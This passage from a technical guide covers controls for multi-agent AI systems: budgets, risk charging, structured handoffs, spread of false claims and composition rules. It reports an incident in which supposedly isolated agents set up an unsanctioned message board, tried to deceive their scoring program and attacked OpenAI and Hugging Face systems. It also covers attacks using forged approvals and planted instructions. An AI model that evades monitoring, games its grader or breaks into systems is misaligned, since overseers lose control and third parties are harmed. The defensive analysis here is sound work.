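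Outside services are harder to control. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation from those that span several, where no single organisation can control every agent. If the tester sends the repair branch to an outside testing company, the shop can decide whether to allow the request and which files may leave, but it can't check or count the agents that the company then creates to work on those files.

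## Budgets for compute and risk

If a coordinator creates five agents, each of those creates five more, and each of these creates another five, the system has

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156

agents. The gate may have had good reasons to approve every request. One more generation would bring the total to 781.

A designer can slow this growth by limiting the depth or the fan-out, which is the number of children per agent. Reducing the depth in this example from three to two leaves 31 agents, and reducing the fan-out from five to three leaves 40. A concurrency limit caps how many agents run at once, not the total. A token ceiling caps how much text all the agents together may read and write.

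Default limits vary widely between products. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* listed a default depth of 1 for Codex, with at most six agents open at once. OpenAI warned that a greater depth can turn a broad instruction into repeated fan-out. Claude Code has allowed five levels of sub-agents since June 2026, according to claudefa.st's *nested subagents*. Its scripted workflows can run 16 agents at once and 1,000 in total, according to *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*. *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, from the agent platform OpenClaw, lists defaults of five levels and five active children per agent. Without other limits, those two settings would permit 3,906 agents at once, including the main agent.

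Limiting the number of agents doesn't help when a few fail to stop. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, recount a case from late 2025 in which two of a system's four research agents kept asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for eleven days, and the bill came to $47,000. A token ceiling would have ended the exchange much earlier. According to the blog post *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (2026), all child agents in Codex share a single budget, such as 100,000 tokens, and Codex aborts the turn when it runs out.

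### Dividing a budget among children

Suppose the coordinator may use one million tokens. If every agent starts with a copy of its parent's budget, the 156 agents can use 156 million. A parent must therefore give up whatever it passes on, so that at every level

agent's own use + budgets of its children ≤ agent's budget.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves by induction that this rule keeps a whole tree within the first agent's budget. An agent without children stays within its budget. If an agent's children all stay within theirs, the rule keeps the agent and its children together within the agent's budget, and the same argument applies at each level up to the first agent. Retries don't break the limit because they draw on the same budget.

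Ye and Tan make the rule part of a contract for each agent. The contract specifies inputs, outputs, skills, resource limits, duration, success criteria, and conditions that end the work early. It can limit tokens, web searches and dollars separately, and using up any one of them ends the contract. An orchestrator that delegates work issues smaller contracts, with resources drawn from its own. Ye and Tan suggest that it hold back 10 to 15 percent for coordination and unexpected costs. With a 10 percent reserve, three agents that share 100,000 tokens equally would get 30,000 each. Unused resources return to a common pool.

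Other designs differ mainly in how they track budgets. In *L3M* (2026), a parent lends compute to its child, the harness refuses any loan larger than the parent's remaining budget, and the loan returns to the parent when the child retires. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, reserves each sub-agent's limit from its parent's remaining budget and also debits every payment from the parent. Even a simple budget split can have bugs. An early version of the software in *Concordat* (2026) accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 tokens could have given a child −50 and kept 150. Its developers have since fixed this.

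Ye and Tan tested their contracts on 50 research topics, each handled by three agents. The allowances never added up to more than the total, but in one run an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. Model providers report a call's full token use only when the call ends, so the monitor can block the next call but not the one in progress. Capping the length of each response reduces how far an agent can exceed its allowance.

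In another experiment, a coding agent and a reviewing agent worked on 70 programming problems with and without a contract. The contract cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461. The success rate fell from 60.0 to 52.9 percent, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of this size. The agents under contract also had half as many rounds and received updates on their remaining budget, so it's unclear how much the token limit itself contributed.

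### How budgets fail in practice

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns, dated 2023 to 2026, from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. It adds 47 related reports, such as requests for a missing budget feature, and sorts all 110 by mechanism.

| Mechanism | Reports |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Missing or unreliable cost figures | 22 |
| Context that keeps growing | 13 |
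| Growth in stored data | 13 |
| No overall budget feature | 12 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 |
| Settings dropped without warning | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate costs | 6 |

These counts are approximate, because a second rater agreed only moderately with Khan about the mechanisms. They agreed much more closely on whether a report described a real overrun. Khan chose the projects partly because users had complained about costs, so the catalogue shows that overruns recur in many projects but not how common they are. The largest loss for one user was about $2,150. Developers often fixed a bug within a day or two of a report, but by then at least one user had already paid for the overrun.

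Khan also reproduced the delegation failure. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each needed one model call that cost 23. In all 30 trials, the three agents checked the balance before any of them recorded a cost, and together they spent 69. When the software checked the balance and reserved the money in a single locked step, as the spawn gate does with places for testers, no trial exceeded the budget. The trials were nearly identical, so they show how the failure happens but don't measure how often it occurs.

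Dividing the budget in advance also prevented every overrun, but when each agent got 20 units, none could start because the software set aside 31 units for a call. With the locked shared budget, one agent could start. When the total was 100 units, each share was 33 and all three agents finished. A shared balance therefore makes better use of a small budget, while separate shares stop one agent from using up what the others need.

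The software reserves more than a call usually costs because the cost isn't known in advance. Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times the actual cost. Even that may be too little for models that reason at length before answering, because providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that a limit on visible output may not cover.

Refunds create a further problem when an action has effects outside the system. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two authorised payments, one for agent A and one for agent B. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the reply gets lost, and the controller eventually treats A as failed and refunds A's allowance. B then spends the refund, and A's original payment also goes through. The agents have made three payments on an authorisation for two, although each step looked correct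 at the time.

Zhu and Wang therefore keep an allowance reserved until there is reliable proof that the action did or didn't happen. If no proof arrives, the allowance is lost. They also require the system to assign each payment to one agent in advance, because two agents that lose contact could otherwise both make the last payment. An agent that works for two parents can't add the parents' balances together, since both may refer to the same money. Their proofs and small tests support the design, provided that every payment passes through a trustworthy gateway.

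### Charging for risk when an agent can act

A token budget limits cost, but an agent can do great damage with very few tokens. Small risks also add up over many agents, and Sun's limit on each delegation decision doesn't cap the total. The coordinator could deduct from a total risk allowance for every new agent, but most agents in the repair can't cause an outage. Deducting for each tester would discourage testing without making the shop safer.

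In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, a single-author preprint from September, Wang (2026) proposes Progressive Risk Vesting, which delays drawing on a risk allowance until an agent's activation. The designer first specifies the harm to prevent, such as a payment outage. Agents start in a sandbox, where external controls make that harm impossible. There they can create further agents and use compute, which has its own budget, without drawing on the risk allowance. Activation occurs when an agent receives a capability that can cause the specified harm outside the sandbox.

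In the repair, three patch writers could each work on a copy of the code with their own testers, and none would use any of the risk allowance. The coordinator then picks one patch and asks for a deployer with permission to release it. A separate program, the governor, first applies fixed rules about permissions and destinations, then estimates the chance that this release will cause an outage. If enough of the allowance remains, the governor deducts that amount and authorises one release, both in a single step. Retrying a failed release requires a new estimate and another deduction. The governor makes these deductions even when a person has approved the release.

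Suppose the shop accepts a 1 percent chance of an outage per incident. If the governor deducts 0.4 percent for each of two releases, 0.2 percent remains. The governor would then refuse a third release at 0.4 percent, but the coordinator could ask for a narrower one, perhaps to a few customers at first.

### The condition and the proof

Let Hᵢ be the event that activation i causes the specified harm, and aᵢ the charge for it. Each charge must satisfy

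P(Hᵢ | history) ≤ aᵢ.

The history covers everything the governor could observe before it approved the request, including earlier results and whatever led the parent to choose this agent. If the total allowance is δ, and the charges never add up to more than δ in any run, then

P(harm from any activation) ≤ δ.

The proof is short:

1. The chance that at least one of n activations causes harm is at most P(H₁) + … + P(Hₙ). This holds even if the failures are related.
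2. Each P(Hᵢ) is the average of P(Hᵢ | history) over all possible histories, so it is at most the average of aᵢ.
3. The sum is therefore at most the average total charge, which can't exceed δ because no run exceeds it.
4. Since the limit is the same for every n, it also holds for a tree that never stops growing.

The coordinator may decide what to create as it goes, and the theorem holds without a depth limit. A parent may also pass part of its risk allowance to a child if it gives up that part, as it does with tokens.

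The words "given the history" are essential. Wang gives an example in which half of all candidates carry no risk and the other half carry a risk of 2r, so a monitor that reports r for every candidate is right on average. But the parent may see which candidates are difficult and request authority mainly for those. In the repair, it might fix easy faults with a restart and ask for a release only when the fault is hard to understand. Each release then carries an actual risk of 2r, while the governor still deducts r from the risk budget.

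With r at 1 percent and an allowance of 5 percent, the governor would approve five such releases. If each had a true risk of 2 percent and their failures were independent, the chance of harm would be 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 percent, nearly twice the limit. This can happen without a malicious parent, since sending difficult cases to a more powerful agent is a normal reason to delegate. The governor therefore has to estimate the risk of the releases the coordinator actually selects.

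### How authority spreads

Wang uses a second model to examine what happens when agents with authority grant it to others. It comes from the mathematics of branching processes, which also describes how family names die out. Each authorised agent considers m candidates on average and promotes each with probability s, so it authorises on average

R = m × s

others. Every authorised agent has the same independent chance p of causing harm. Let h be the chance that the whole tree causes none. The first agent must cause no harm, and neither may the trees below its authorised children. If the number of candidates varies randomly around its average according to a Poisson distribution, this gives

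h = (1 − p) × e^(R(h − 1)).

The largest solution between 0 and 1 is the chance of no harm, and total harm is 1 − h.

| Others authorised per agent, on average | Total harm if p = 0.005 | Total harm if p = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When each agent creates an average of 0.6 authorised sub-agents, the chain of authority soon ends. The tree has 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 authorised agents on average, so total harm is roughly 2.5 times the harm from one agent. At 1.0, total harm falls only with the square root of p, as the approximate figure in the table shows. At 1.4, there is a 51.10 percent chance that the chain never ends. An endless chain eventually causes harm however careful each agent is, so making individual agents 500 times safer barely changes the result.

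If each authorised agent considers three candidates, R stays below 1 only if agents promote fewer than a third of them on average. Promoting 20 percent gives an R of 0.6, and promoting 47 percent gives about 1.4. Staying below a third is "safe" only in the sense that the chain dies out and total harm shrinks in proportion to p. Wang's stricter condition, R ≤ 1 − p/δ, keeps expected charges within a total allowance δ, where p is also the charge per activation. If p is 0.5 percent and δ is 1 percent, R can be at most 0.5, so agents may promote at most one in six of the candidates they consider. These are averages over many runs, so the governor must still track the charges in each run.

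If each agent creates 1.4 authorised sub-agents on average, a tree limited to three generations below the first agent contains an average of 7.1 authorised agents, including the first. With p at 0.005, the probability of any harm is then at most 3.6 percent, compared with 52 percent for an unlimited tree. The repair policy doesn't let the deployer create agents, so authority to release can't spread from one deployer to another.

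### More candidates for the same risk

With the same checks, charges and compute limits, charging at activation gives the system at least as many options as charging at creation. The agents that receive authority all come from those created, so their total charge can't exceed the total for all created agents. Wang ran a simulation to see how much the extra options might help.

Each of 200,000 simulated runs had a risk allowance of 0.05, with 0.01 deducted per agent. The parent saw a noisy quality score for each candidate and activated the highest-scoring one. Wang measured net utility as the chosen candidate's true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, minus 0.004 for each candidate created. Wang used half the runs to choose the number of candidates and the other half to test that choice.

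When every new agent incurred the charge, the allowance covered only five candidates, and mean net utility was 0.6971. When agents incurred the charge at activation instead, the best number of candidates was 14, and mean net utility rose to 0.7372, a gain of 5.75 percent. The simulation used invented candidates, so the results don't show how many patch writers a shop should create.

The comparison also assumes that the alternative never refunds the charge for a discarded candidate. A system that returned unused risk allowances, as *L3M* does with compute, could create five candidates, discard four, and use the returned allowance to create four more. It could also reach 14, but more slowly. Charging at activation seems better mainly because it lets all the candidates work at the same time.

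Wang also shows how a designer could trade off risk and compute by assigning a weight to each. Another authorised agent is worth adding if its expected benefit, minus its weighted compute use, is at least as large as the weighted risk it adds. The weight on risk usually rises as the risk allowance shrinks, so the designer drops the least useful grants of authority first. To calculate this weight, the designer would need good estimates of the benefit and risk of every type of agent.

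### What the guarantee depends on

The sandbox must block every route to the specified harm. A patch writer without internet access can't cause an outage while it works, but its patch leaves the sandbox when the deployer releases it. The risk counted against the budget for the release must therefore include any bug or hidden instruction in the patch. The risk counted also depends on how the shop defines harm. If the shop specifies only outages, a leak of customers' details doesn't count against the budget. If it also specifies unauthorised access to those details, the log reader may need an activation before it opens the logs.

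Valid charges are probably the hardest requirement to meet. Wang's theorem assumes them, and the preprint offers no tested way to calculate them. A score from a trained monitor isn't enough by itself. To support a charge of 0.5 percent with 95 percent confidence from past results alone, the shop would need about 600 comparable releases with no outages. The coordinator would need to have chosen those releases the same way it chose the new one. A new model or a deliberate attack could also make the past results unreliable for predicting the new release's risk.

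Agents that share a model or a tool may also share a defect. The main theorem still holds if every charge includes the shared risk, but an estimate based on a faulty test environment would leave it out. The branching figures assume failures are independent. If there were a 1 percent chance of a shared defect that always causes harm, the total of 1.23 percent in the table would rise to 2.2 percent, and making each agent individually safer could not bring it below 1 percent.

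Nobody has yet tested Progressive Risk Vesting on working agents, and all of Wang's numerical results come from calculations and synthetic data. Wang suggests a trial that would use disposable coding environments and simulated banking tasks to compare the method with unrestricted agent creation and with a charge for every new agent. The main proof uses standard probability and is easy to check, so the trial would mostly test the estimates and the sandbox.

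Until a shop has risk estimates it can trust, it can limit the number of actions instead. The gate could allow two releases per incident and require the engineer's permission for a third. This limit doesn't measure the probability of harm, but software can enforce it exactly, as long as releases with unknown outcomes count toward the two.

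## Handoffs, shared state and unplanned channels

A limit of two releases caps the damage from a bad patch, but whether the patch is correct depends largely on what the log reader tells the patch writer and what the tester tells the deployer. A handoff is when one agent passes a task, a result or context to another. Each handoff can lose a fact or introduce a false one.

### Four ways to coordinate

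Agents can coordinate through an orchestrator, a fixed pipeline, a shared workspace or direct messages. With an orchestrator, every task and result passes through one place. In a pipeline, the designer fixes the order, and each agent passes its result to the next. In a shared workspace, agents read and write common files, such as the incident ticket. With direct messages, any agent can contact any other.

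These arrangements leave different evidence for an inspector, who may be the engineer or a monitoring program.

| Arrangement | What an inspector can read | What the inspector may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | All assignments and reports, in one log | Facts that an agent left out of its report |
| Fixed pipeline | The input and output of each stage | Whether a stage checked its input or only passed it on |
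| Shared workspace | The current files, and older versions if the system keeps them | Which agents relied on an entry, unless the system logs reads |
| Direct messages | Every message, if all of them pass through one logged gateway | Whole conversations, if they don't |

Five agents that all message one another use up to 20 one-way channels, while a coordinator and four agents that talk only to it use 8. The system with a coordinator is therefore easier to inspect, but it concentrates power in one agent. Many systems mix the two arrangements. In the repair, the coordinator assigns most of the work, but the patch writer deals directly with its tester, and both use the repair branch.

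A pipeline can log every step and still do poor work. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline that produced a confident probability although its later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In a shared workspace, agents may treat a guess as fact once it has been saved. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists storing and reusing unverified claims among the ways errors spread. Each entry in the incident ticket should therefore show which agent wrote it, on what evidence, and whether anyone has checked it.

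### A finding as free text and as a form

Suppose the log reader reports that errors began after "tonight's release" and that the card code looks wrong. The shop made two releases that night, at 01:20 and 02:06, and both changed card code. The patch writer could ask which release the log reader means, but it could also pick one and start work.

The four-field form from the patch writer's specification exposes the gap:

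```
finding
    error type             invalid card expiry date
    time of first error    02:10
    release number         (empty)
    files changed          (empty)

before the patch writer starts:
    if the release number is not in the release history:
        treat it as empty
    if any field is empty or "unknown":
        do not start
        ask the log reader for that field
        if the answer is still missing, ask the engineer
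```

The harness applies this rule, so detecting missing information doesn't depend on the patch writer's model. The log reader gets a specific question, looks up the release history and fills in the number. This takes a few seconds, whereas a patch for the wrong release could use up much of the patch writer's 30 minutes.

The form accepts "unknown" because a model that must fill every field may invent a value. Checking the release history catches only numbers that don't exist, so a real number for the wrong release would pass. An optional note could hold observations the form's designer didn't foresee, such as the fact that only one bank's cards fail. The harness would show the note to the engineer but not to the deployer, because it could repeat an instruction planted in the logs.

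Strict formats can also cause failures. *MASLab* (2025) found that format errors made up 22 to 57 percent of one framework's failures, depending on the benchmark, when it ran on a model with 14 billion parameters. Newer models probably follow formats better. A format error is at least easier to notice than a vague sentence, because it stops the work instead of letting it continue in the wrong direction.

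### Measuring failures between agents

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) was an early attempt to count such failures. It sorted the failures in 1,642 records of agent runs, from seven frameworks, into 14 kinds. About 32.3 percent of the failures came from misalignment between agents, including the 6.8 percent in which an agent went ahead without asking for clarification. The models and frameworks are now old, so these shares are mainly of historical interest.

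Lost messages account for little of that 32.3 percent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which prints the same breakdown, lists withheld information at 0.8 percent, ignored input from another agent at 1.9 percent, and drifting from the assigned task at 7.4 percent. Forms can't prevent most of these failures, and Cemri and colleagues warn that message protocols alone are often not enough. According to *ToMAS* (2026), role specifications and standard procedures reduce design failures, but agents that exchange messages successfully still often fail to combine what they know.

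A newer classification, in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), draws only on failed runs in which agents exchanged messages over several rounds, so it can't show how often agents behave the same way and still succeed. According to *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, failure to verify results strongly predicts task failure. Engineers can't rely on error messages to reveal these verification failures, because *MAESTRO* (2026) found that faulty runs often finish without one.

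*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tests handoffs with multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor solves the question with that answer in view, and a critic reviews the result. In the simple version, each agent passes on the question and a one-letter answer. In the structured version, software also validates each output and passes it on in a consistent format. Barrak tried eight combinations of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of questions.

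Structured handoffs raised accuracy in 17 of the 24 comparisons, left it unchanged in two, and lowered it in five, by at most 2.3 points. The largest gain came on programming questions, where three Claude agents improved from 61.4 to 97.6 percent. Gains on logic questions were much smaller.

The simple pipelines apparently went wrong on programming because the last model answered more or less afresh. Every simple pipeline that ended with Gemini scored 99.2 percent, while those that ended with GPT-4o scored 72 to 73 percent and those that ended with Claude scored 61 to 64 percent. Even when two Gemini agents were right, GPT-4o could replace their answer with a wrong one. With structured handoffs, the pipeline of two Gemini agents followed by GPT-4o scored 98.4 percent. Gemini alone had scored 99.2 percent, so the structured handoffs mostly preserved what the first agent already had right.

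Barrak also measured how often an agent repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a correct one. Claude had a repair rate of 10.0 percent and a harm rate of 0.25 percent as an executor, but 3.0 percent and 1.9 percent as a critic, so a reviewer can undo a good part of its own benefit. These rates partly reflect an agent's position. Claude sometimes followed GPT-4o, whose plans were wrong 40.5 percent of the time on one set of questions, so it had many errors to repair.

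The structured pipelines cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the slower ones took 20 to 25 seconds per question. The gains may not extend to software repair, because a one-letter answer is far easier to hand over than a patch.

### How one false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists model an infection. Let sᵢ be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in the current round. An agent that reads a colleague's output adopts the claim from it with probability β, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. In the next round,

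sᵢ(next) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ + (1 − sᵢ) × [1 − ∏(1 − β × sⱼ)].

The product ∏ runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term covers agents that keep relying on the claim, and the second covers those that adopt it from at least one other agent.

In the researchers' experiments, β was 0.37 for systems in which all agents message one another. An agent that reads the claim from one other agent adopts it with a probability of 37 percent. If it reads the claim from three agents, the probability rises to 1 − 0.63³, or 75 percent. All three may have copied the claim from the same log reader, in which case the repetition makes adoption more likely without adding evidence.

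A claim that few agents hold tends to spread if

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ, the spectral radius of the network, measures how strongly messages feed back among the agents. If all five repair agents could message one another, ρ would be 4 and the left side 1.48, while the fitted δ is only 0.025. In a strictly one-way pipeline ρ is 0, because nothing returns to an earlier agent. The formula then predicts no growth, but a false claim can still pass from each stage to the next. Xie and colleagues call the criterion a heuristic for early analysis and don't offer it as a calibrated measure of risk.

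In their main experiment, they gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source. In five of the six common frameworks they tested, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even though some of these systems had a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. In systems with an orchestrator, it mattered a great deal where the error began. In one framework, an error spread to 100 percent of the system when it began with the orchestrator and to 9.7 percent when it began with a worker. Workers rarely filter out an orchestrator's mistakes, although it can filter out theirs.

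The researchers also varied when they corrected the error. Corrections at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of contaminated work, and corrections at step 6 came after 3.9 rounds. This average almost has to rise when the correction comes later. It shows that late corrections leave more work to redo, but it doesn't show that they fail.

### False consensus and shared models

Xie and colleagues define false consensus as a state in which the share of agents relying on a false claim stays above a set threshold for several rounds. To an outside observer, it looks like well-founded agreement. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case in which criticism among agents suppressed a correct minority view.

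Agents that run the same model can also make the same error without exchanging any messages. Suppose a patch writer and two reviewers each miss a bug in 10 percent of cases. If their misses are independent, all three miss it in 0.1 percent of cases. But if a blind spot in their shared model causes eight of those ten percentage points, all three miss it in about 8 percent.

Using a different model for review may help, but Barrak's results don't establish that it does. Three GPT-4o agents with structured handoffs scored 71.4 percent on logic questions. Using Claude and Gemini for the last two roles raised the score to 80.6 percent. But Gemini alone scored 84.5 percent, so the improvement may come from using a stronger model rather than from mixing models.

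Xie and colleagues built a software layer that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones and sends back to the sender, with an explanation, any that contradict them. For the rest, the operator chooses between labelling them as uncertain and verifying some or all of them. The layer also records where each claim came from, which is different from recording which agent created which.

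The layer kept the planted claim out of the final result in 89 percent of runs at the setting that used the fewest tokens and in 94 percent at the strictest, compared with 32 percent when agents reviewed their own output. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens per safe, completed task, compared with 21,200 for the lowest-token setting and 12,700 for self-review. When the researchers kept detection but removed blocking, the claim stayed out of the final result in only 3.1 percent of runs, almost the same as with no protection. The layer also checked claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves. A team in the middle of an outage may have no such reference for the cause of a new fault.

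### When an approval counts as proof

In these experiments, a false claim rarely reached the final result when it was stated plainly. When the message presented the claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, it reached the final result in 85 to 100 percent of runs in five frameworks and in 32 to 52 percent in the sixth. An agent that treats such a statement as proof lets whoever wrote it use the agent's authority, as Hardy's compiler did.

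In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a pipeline whose last agent doesn't accept an approval as proof. A supervisor passes each task to a researcher, a validator and then an executor that can change a sandboxed email store. Before it acts, the executor requires a signed token that is valid once and only for that task. It then rechecks whether the action is allowed, using a separate policy.

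The researchers ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, three times each with a single model. In one attack, a compromised validator held the key for signing tokens and approved everything. In the other, a document retrieved by the researcher agent contained a false statement that someone had already approved the task.

| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks carried out | Validator's review bypassed | Safe tasks blocked |
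|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised validator | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Compromised validator | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| False approval in a document | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| False approval in a document | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With the checks on, the validator remained fully compromised, but none of its approvals led to an unsafe action, because the policy check blocked them. In a smaller test, the policy check alone also let no unsafe action through. The token check alone gave the same result as no protection, because the attacker could sign valid tokens, and a valid signature confirms only where an approval came from. Tokens should still help against attackers who lack the key, but this experiment didn't test that.

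The 0 percent rate in the main trials shows that the executor enforced the policy it received. It doesn't show whether the system could recognise an unsafe action by itself, because the policy contained the same labels that the researchers used to grade the tasks as safe or unsafe. Safin and colleagues repeated the attacks with a handwritten list of permitted actions and resources that didn't use the labels, and the rate was again 0 percent. But the same group wrote both the list and the tasks, and the list matched the labels on all 60. A real policy will have gaps, and the executor would carry out a harmful action that the policy wrongly allowed.

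The false document caused no unsafe actions, but it led the validator to block about half of the safe tasks. The difference between 59.3 and 49.1 percent is within the margin of error. An extra model that removed claims of prior approval before the validator read them cut the share of safe tasks blocked to 7.4 percent. The validator then wrongly approved 4.2 percent of the unsafe tasks, but the executor stopped all of those. The planted approvals were conspicuous, so subtler ones might get past both models more often.

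In the repair, the gateway in front of the production servers acts as the executor. It should get the test result from the test environment's own record, so that a false report from a compromised tester isn't enough to allow a release.

### Agents that found a channel of their own

All these checks apply to channels that the designer knows about. OpenAI reports that in July 2026, its agents unexpectedly began to communicate through an internal service that existed for another purpose. The company was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models in an environment designed to be isolated, with some safeguards turned off. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models went on to compromise parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

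METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the supposedly isolated agents used an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were, by mistake, impossible to solve, and they were looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how that program worked.

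The agents also delegated work. One of them sent about 10 percent of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it. OpenAI had not planned an orchestrator for these agents. A policy check on creating sub-agents would not have caught this agent, because it recruited agents that were already running.

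According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff had traced a monitoring tool's alert on 27 June to agents using an improvised message board, but decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that worked with METR on the investigation, notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had used such boards in training since May.

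METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also found that the agents under investigation had used other, less important boards, and that their data missed a small part of the communication. The case can't show how often ordinary agents would do the same, since these models ran with reduced safeguards on hacking tasks. Still, these agents communicated under a plan that allowed no communication, so an approved plan is not evidence that other channels don't exist.

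For the repair system, the shop needs a list of everything that two agents can both reach, including caches, package stores, test servers and log systems, as well as a list of permitted handoffs. Like a shared folder, any of these services could undo the split between the log reader and the web researcher. Running separate copies of them removes some of these routes. The shop can also place a harmless marker in one agent's sandbox and search for it in the others, though this only tests the routes somebody thought of. If the marker turns up where it shouldn't, the shop should stop the agents until it knows what else has passed along that route.

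## Blocking harmful combinations of permitted actions

Agents can also leak data through channels that the shop has approved. Suppose the coordinator creates a notice writer, which may post messages on the shop's public status page. The log reader sends the coordinator an error report containing a customer's name, and the coordinator passes the report to the notice writer, which publishes it. Software that checks each action alone finds nothing wrong, because the log reader may read logs and the notice writer may post notices.

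A composition restriction forbids such a combination. To apply it, the software needs a history of what every agent in the session has done, since neither agent's own history contains both actions.

This kind of failure doesn't require an attacker. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task and limited how much it could disclose in total. Qwen3-30B, a small open model, exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs, although every step was permitted. Checking each action against the task's purpose only reduced this to 20 of 60. A check that added up the disclosures prevented every failure and blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

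### Pairs and ordered sequences

In Muruaga's model, the Agentic Principal Chain, the coordinator's scope already contains the forbidden pair "read logs + publish notice". The model also supports ordered sequences, for leaks that take three or more steps. A gateway outside the agents keeps one history for the whole session and checks each request like this:

```
check(action):
    for each forbidden pair that includes this type of action:
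        if the history contains the other type:    refuse
    for each forbidden sequence that ends with this type:
        if the history contains the earlier steps,
        in order:                                  refuse
    add this type to the history
    allow
```

The first four requests below form an allowed sequence. The fifth turns it into a forbidden one.

| Request | History of the session | Decision |
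|---|---|---|
| Log reader: read logs | Empty | Allow |
| Patch writer: edit code | Read logs | Allow |
| Tester: run code | Read logs, edit code | Allow |
| Deployer: release | Read logs, edit code, run code | Allow |
| Notice writer: publish notice | Read logs, edit code, run code, release | Refuse |

A forbidden pair applies in either order. If the notice writer first posted "We are investigating a payment problem", the gateway would deny the log reader access to the logs, and the repair would stop. A rule that forbids only publishing after reading the logs would allow the early notice and still block the leak.

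Ordered rules can also catch data that moves in stages. In one of Muruaga's examples, an agent is allowed to read a document and send an internal message, but not to read a document, write a file and then send an internal message. The rule still applies if the agent takes unrelated actions in between. It would also block an agent that reads a report, writes a summary and sends it to a colleague, since those are the same three steps. Whoever starts a session can lift a forbidden pair when the task explicitly needs both actions, but not a forbidden sequence.

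### The soundness theorem

Muruaga proves that these checks work under certain conditions. The theorem covers outcomes that require at least two types of action. No sequence of admitted actions can produce a forbidden outcome if:

- the rules are complete, meaning that for every forbidden outcome they prohibit at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires;
- the gateway admits actions one at a time;
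- the rules stay the same throughout the session.

The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose an admitted sequence produced a forbidden outcome. Then both actions in one of the prohibited pairs, s and t, must have occurred.
2. The gateway admits actions one at a time, so one of them came later. Call it t.
3. When the gateway checked t, the history already contained s.
4. The rules hadn't changed, so the gateway would have refused t. This contradicts the assumption that it admitted both.

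A similar argument applies to ordered sequences. Most of the difficulty is in making the rules complete, and designers can't use the theorem to check whether they are.

Admitting actions one at a time is harder when agents work simultaneously. Suppose the log reader asks to read the logs just as the notice writer asks to publish. If two gateways each check the history before either has updated it, both requests pass. The gateways therefore need a shared history that only one of them can check and update at a time. The budget balance that three agents overspent in Khan's trials needed the same protection. Enforcing this limit is easy on one machine but harder when gateways run in several places, because they have to agree on the order of requests. A gateway that loses contact with the shared history should refuse requests.

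Delayed effects are also a problem. Suppose a notice passes an ordered check before anyone has read the logs, then waits in a queue where an agent can still edit it. The gateway has approved the posting without checking the final text. Zhou and Zhang list related cases, such as a sub-agent that continues after its parent has changed the plan, and a retry of an action whose outcome is unknown. They conclude that checking only the first call isn't enough.

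### Six checks on every action

The composition rules are part of a larger procedure. Before any action runs, the Agentic Principal Chain requires all of these checks to pass:

1. **Identity:** the agent has a verified place in the chain of delegation.
2. **Scope:** the action is within the agent's scope and budget and doesn't complete a forbidden combination.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
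4. **Approval:** a high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action and its arguments.
5. **Evidence:** the gateway can record the action in a tamper-evident log.
6. **Intent:** the action fits the purpose declared at the start of the session.

On an idle laptop, all six together took a median of 0.05 milliseconds, and 99 percent of checks finished within 0.24 milliseconds. These times exclude network delays and were measured one request at a time, so they don't show how long agents would wait for a busy shared gateway.

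### How the checks performed

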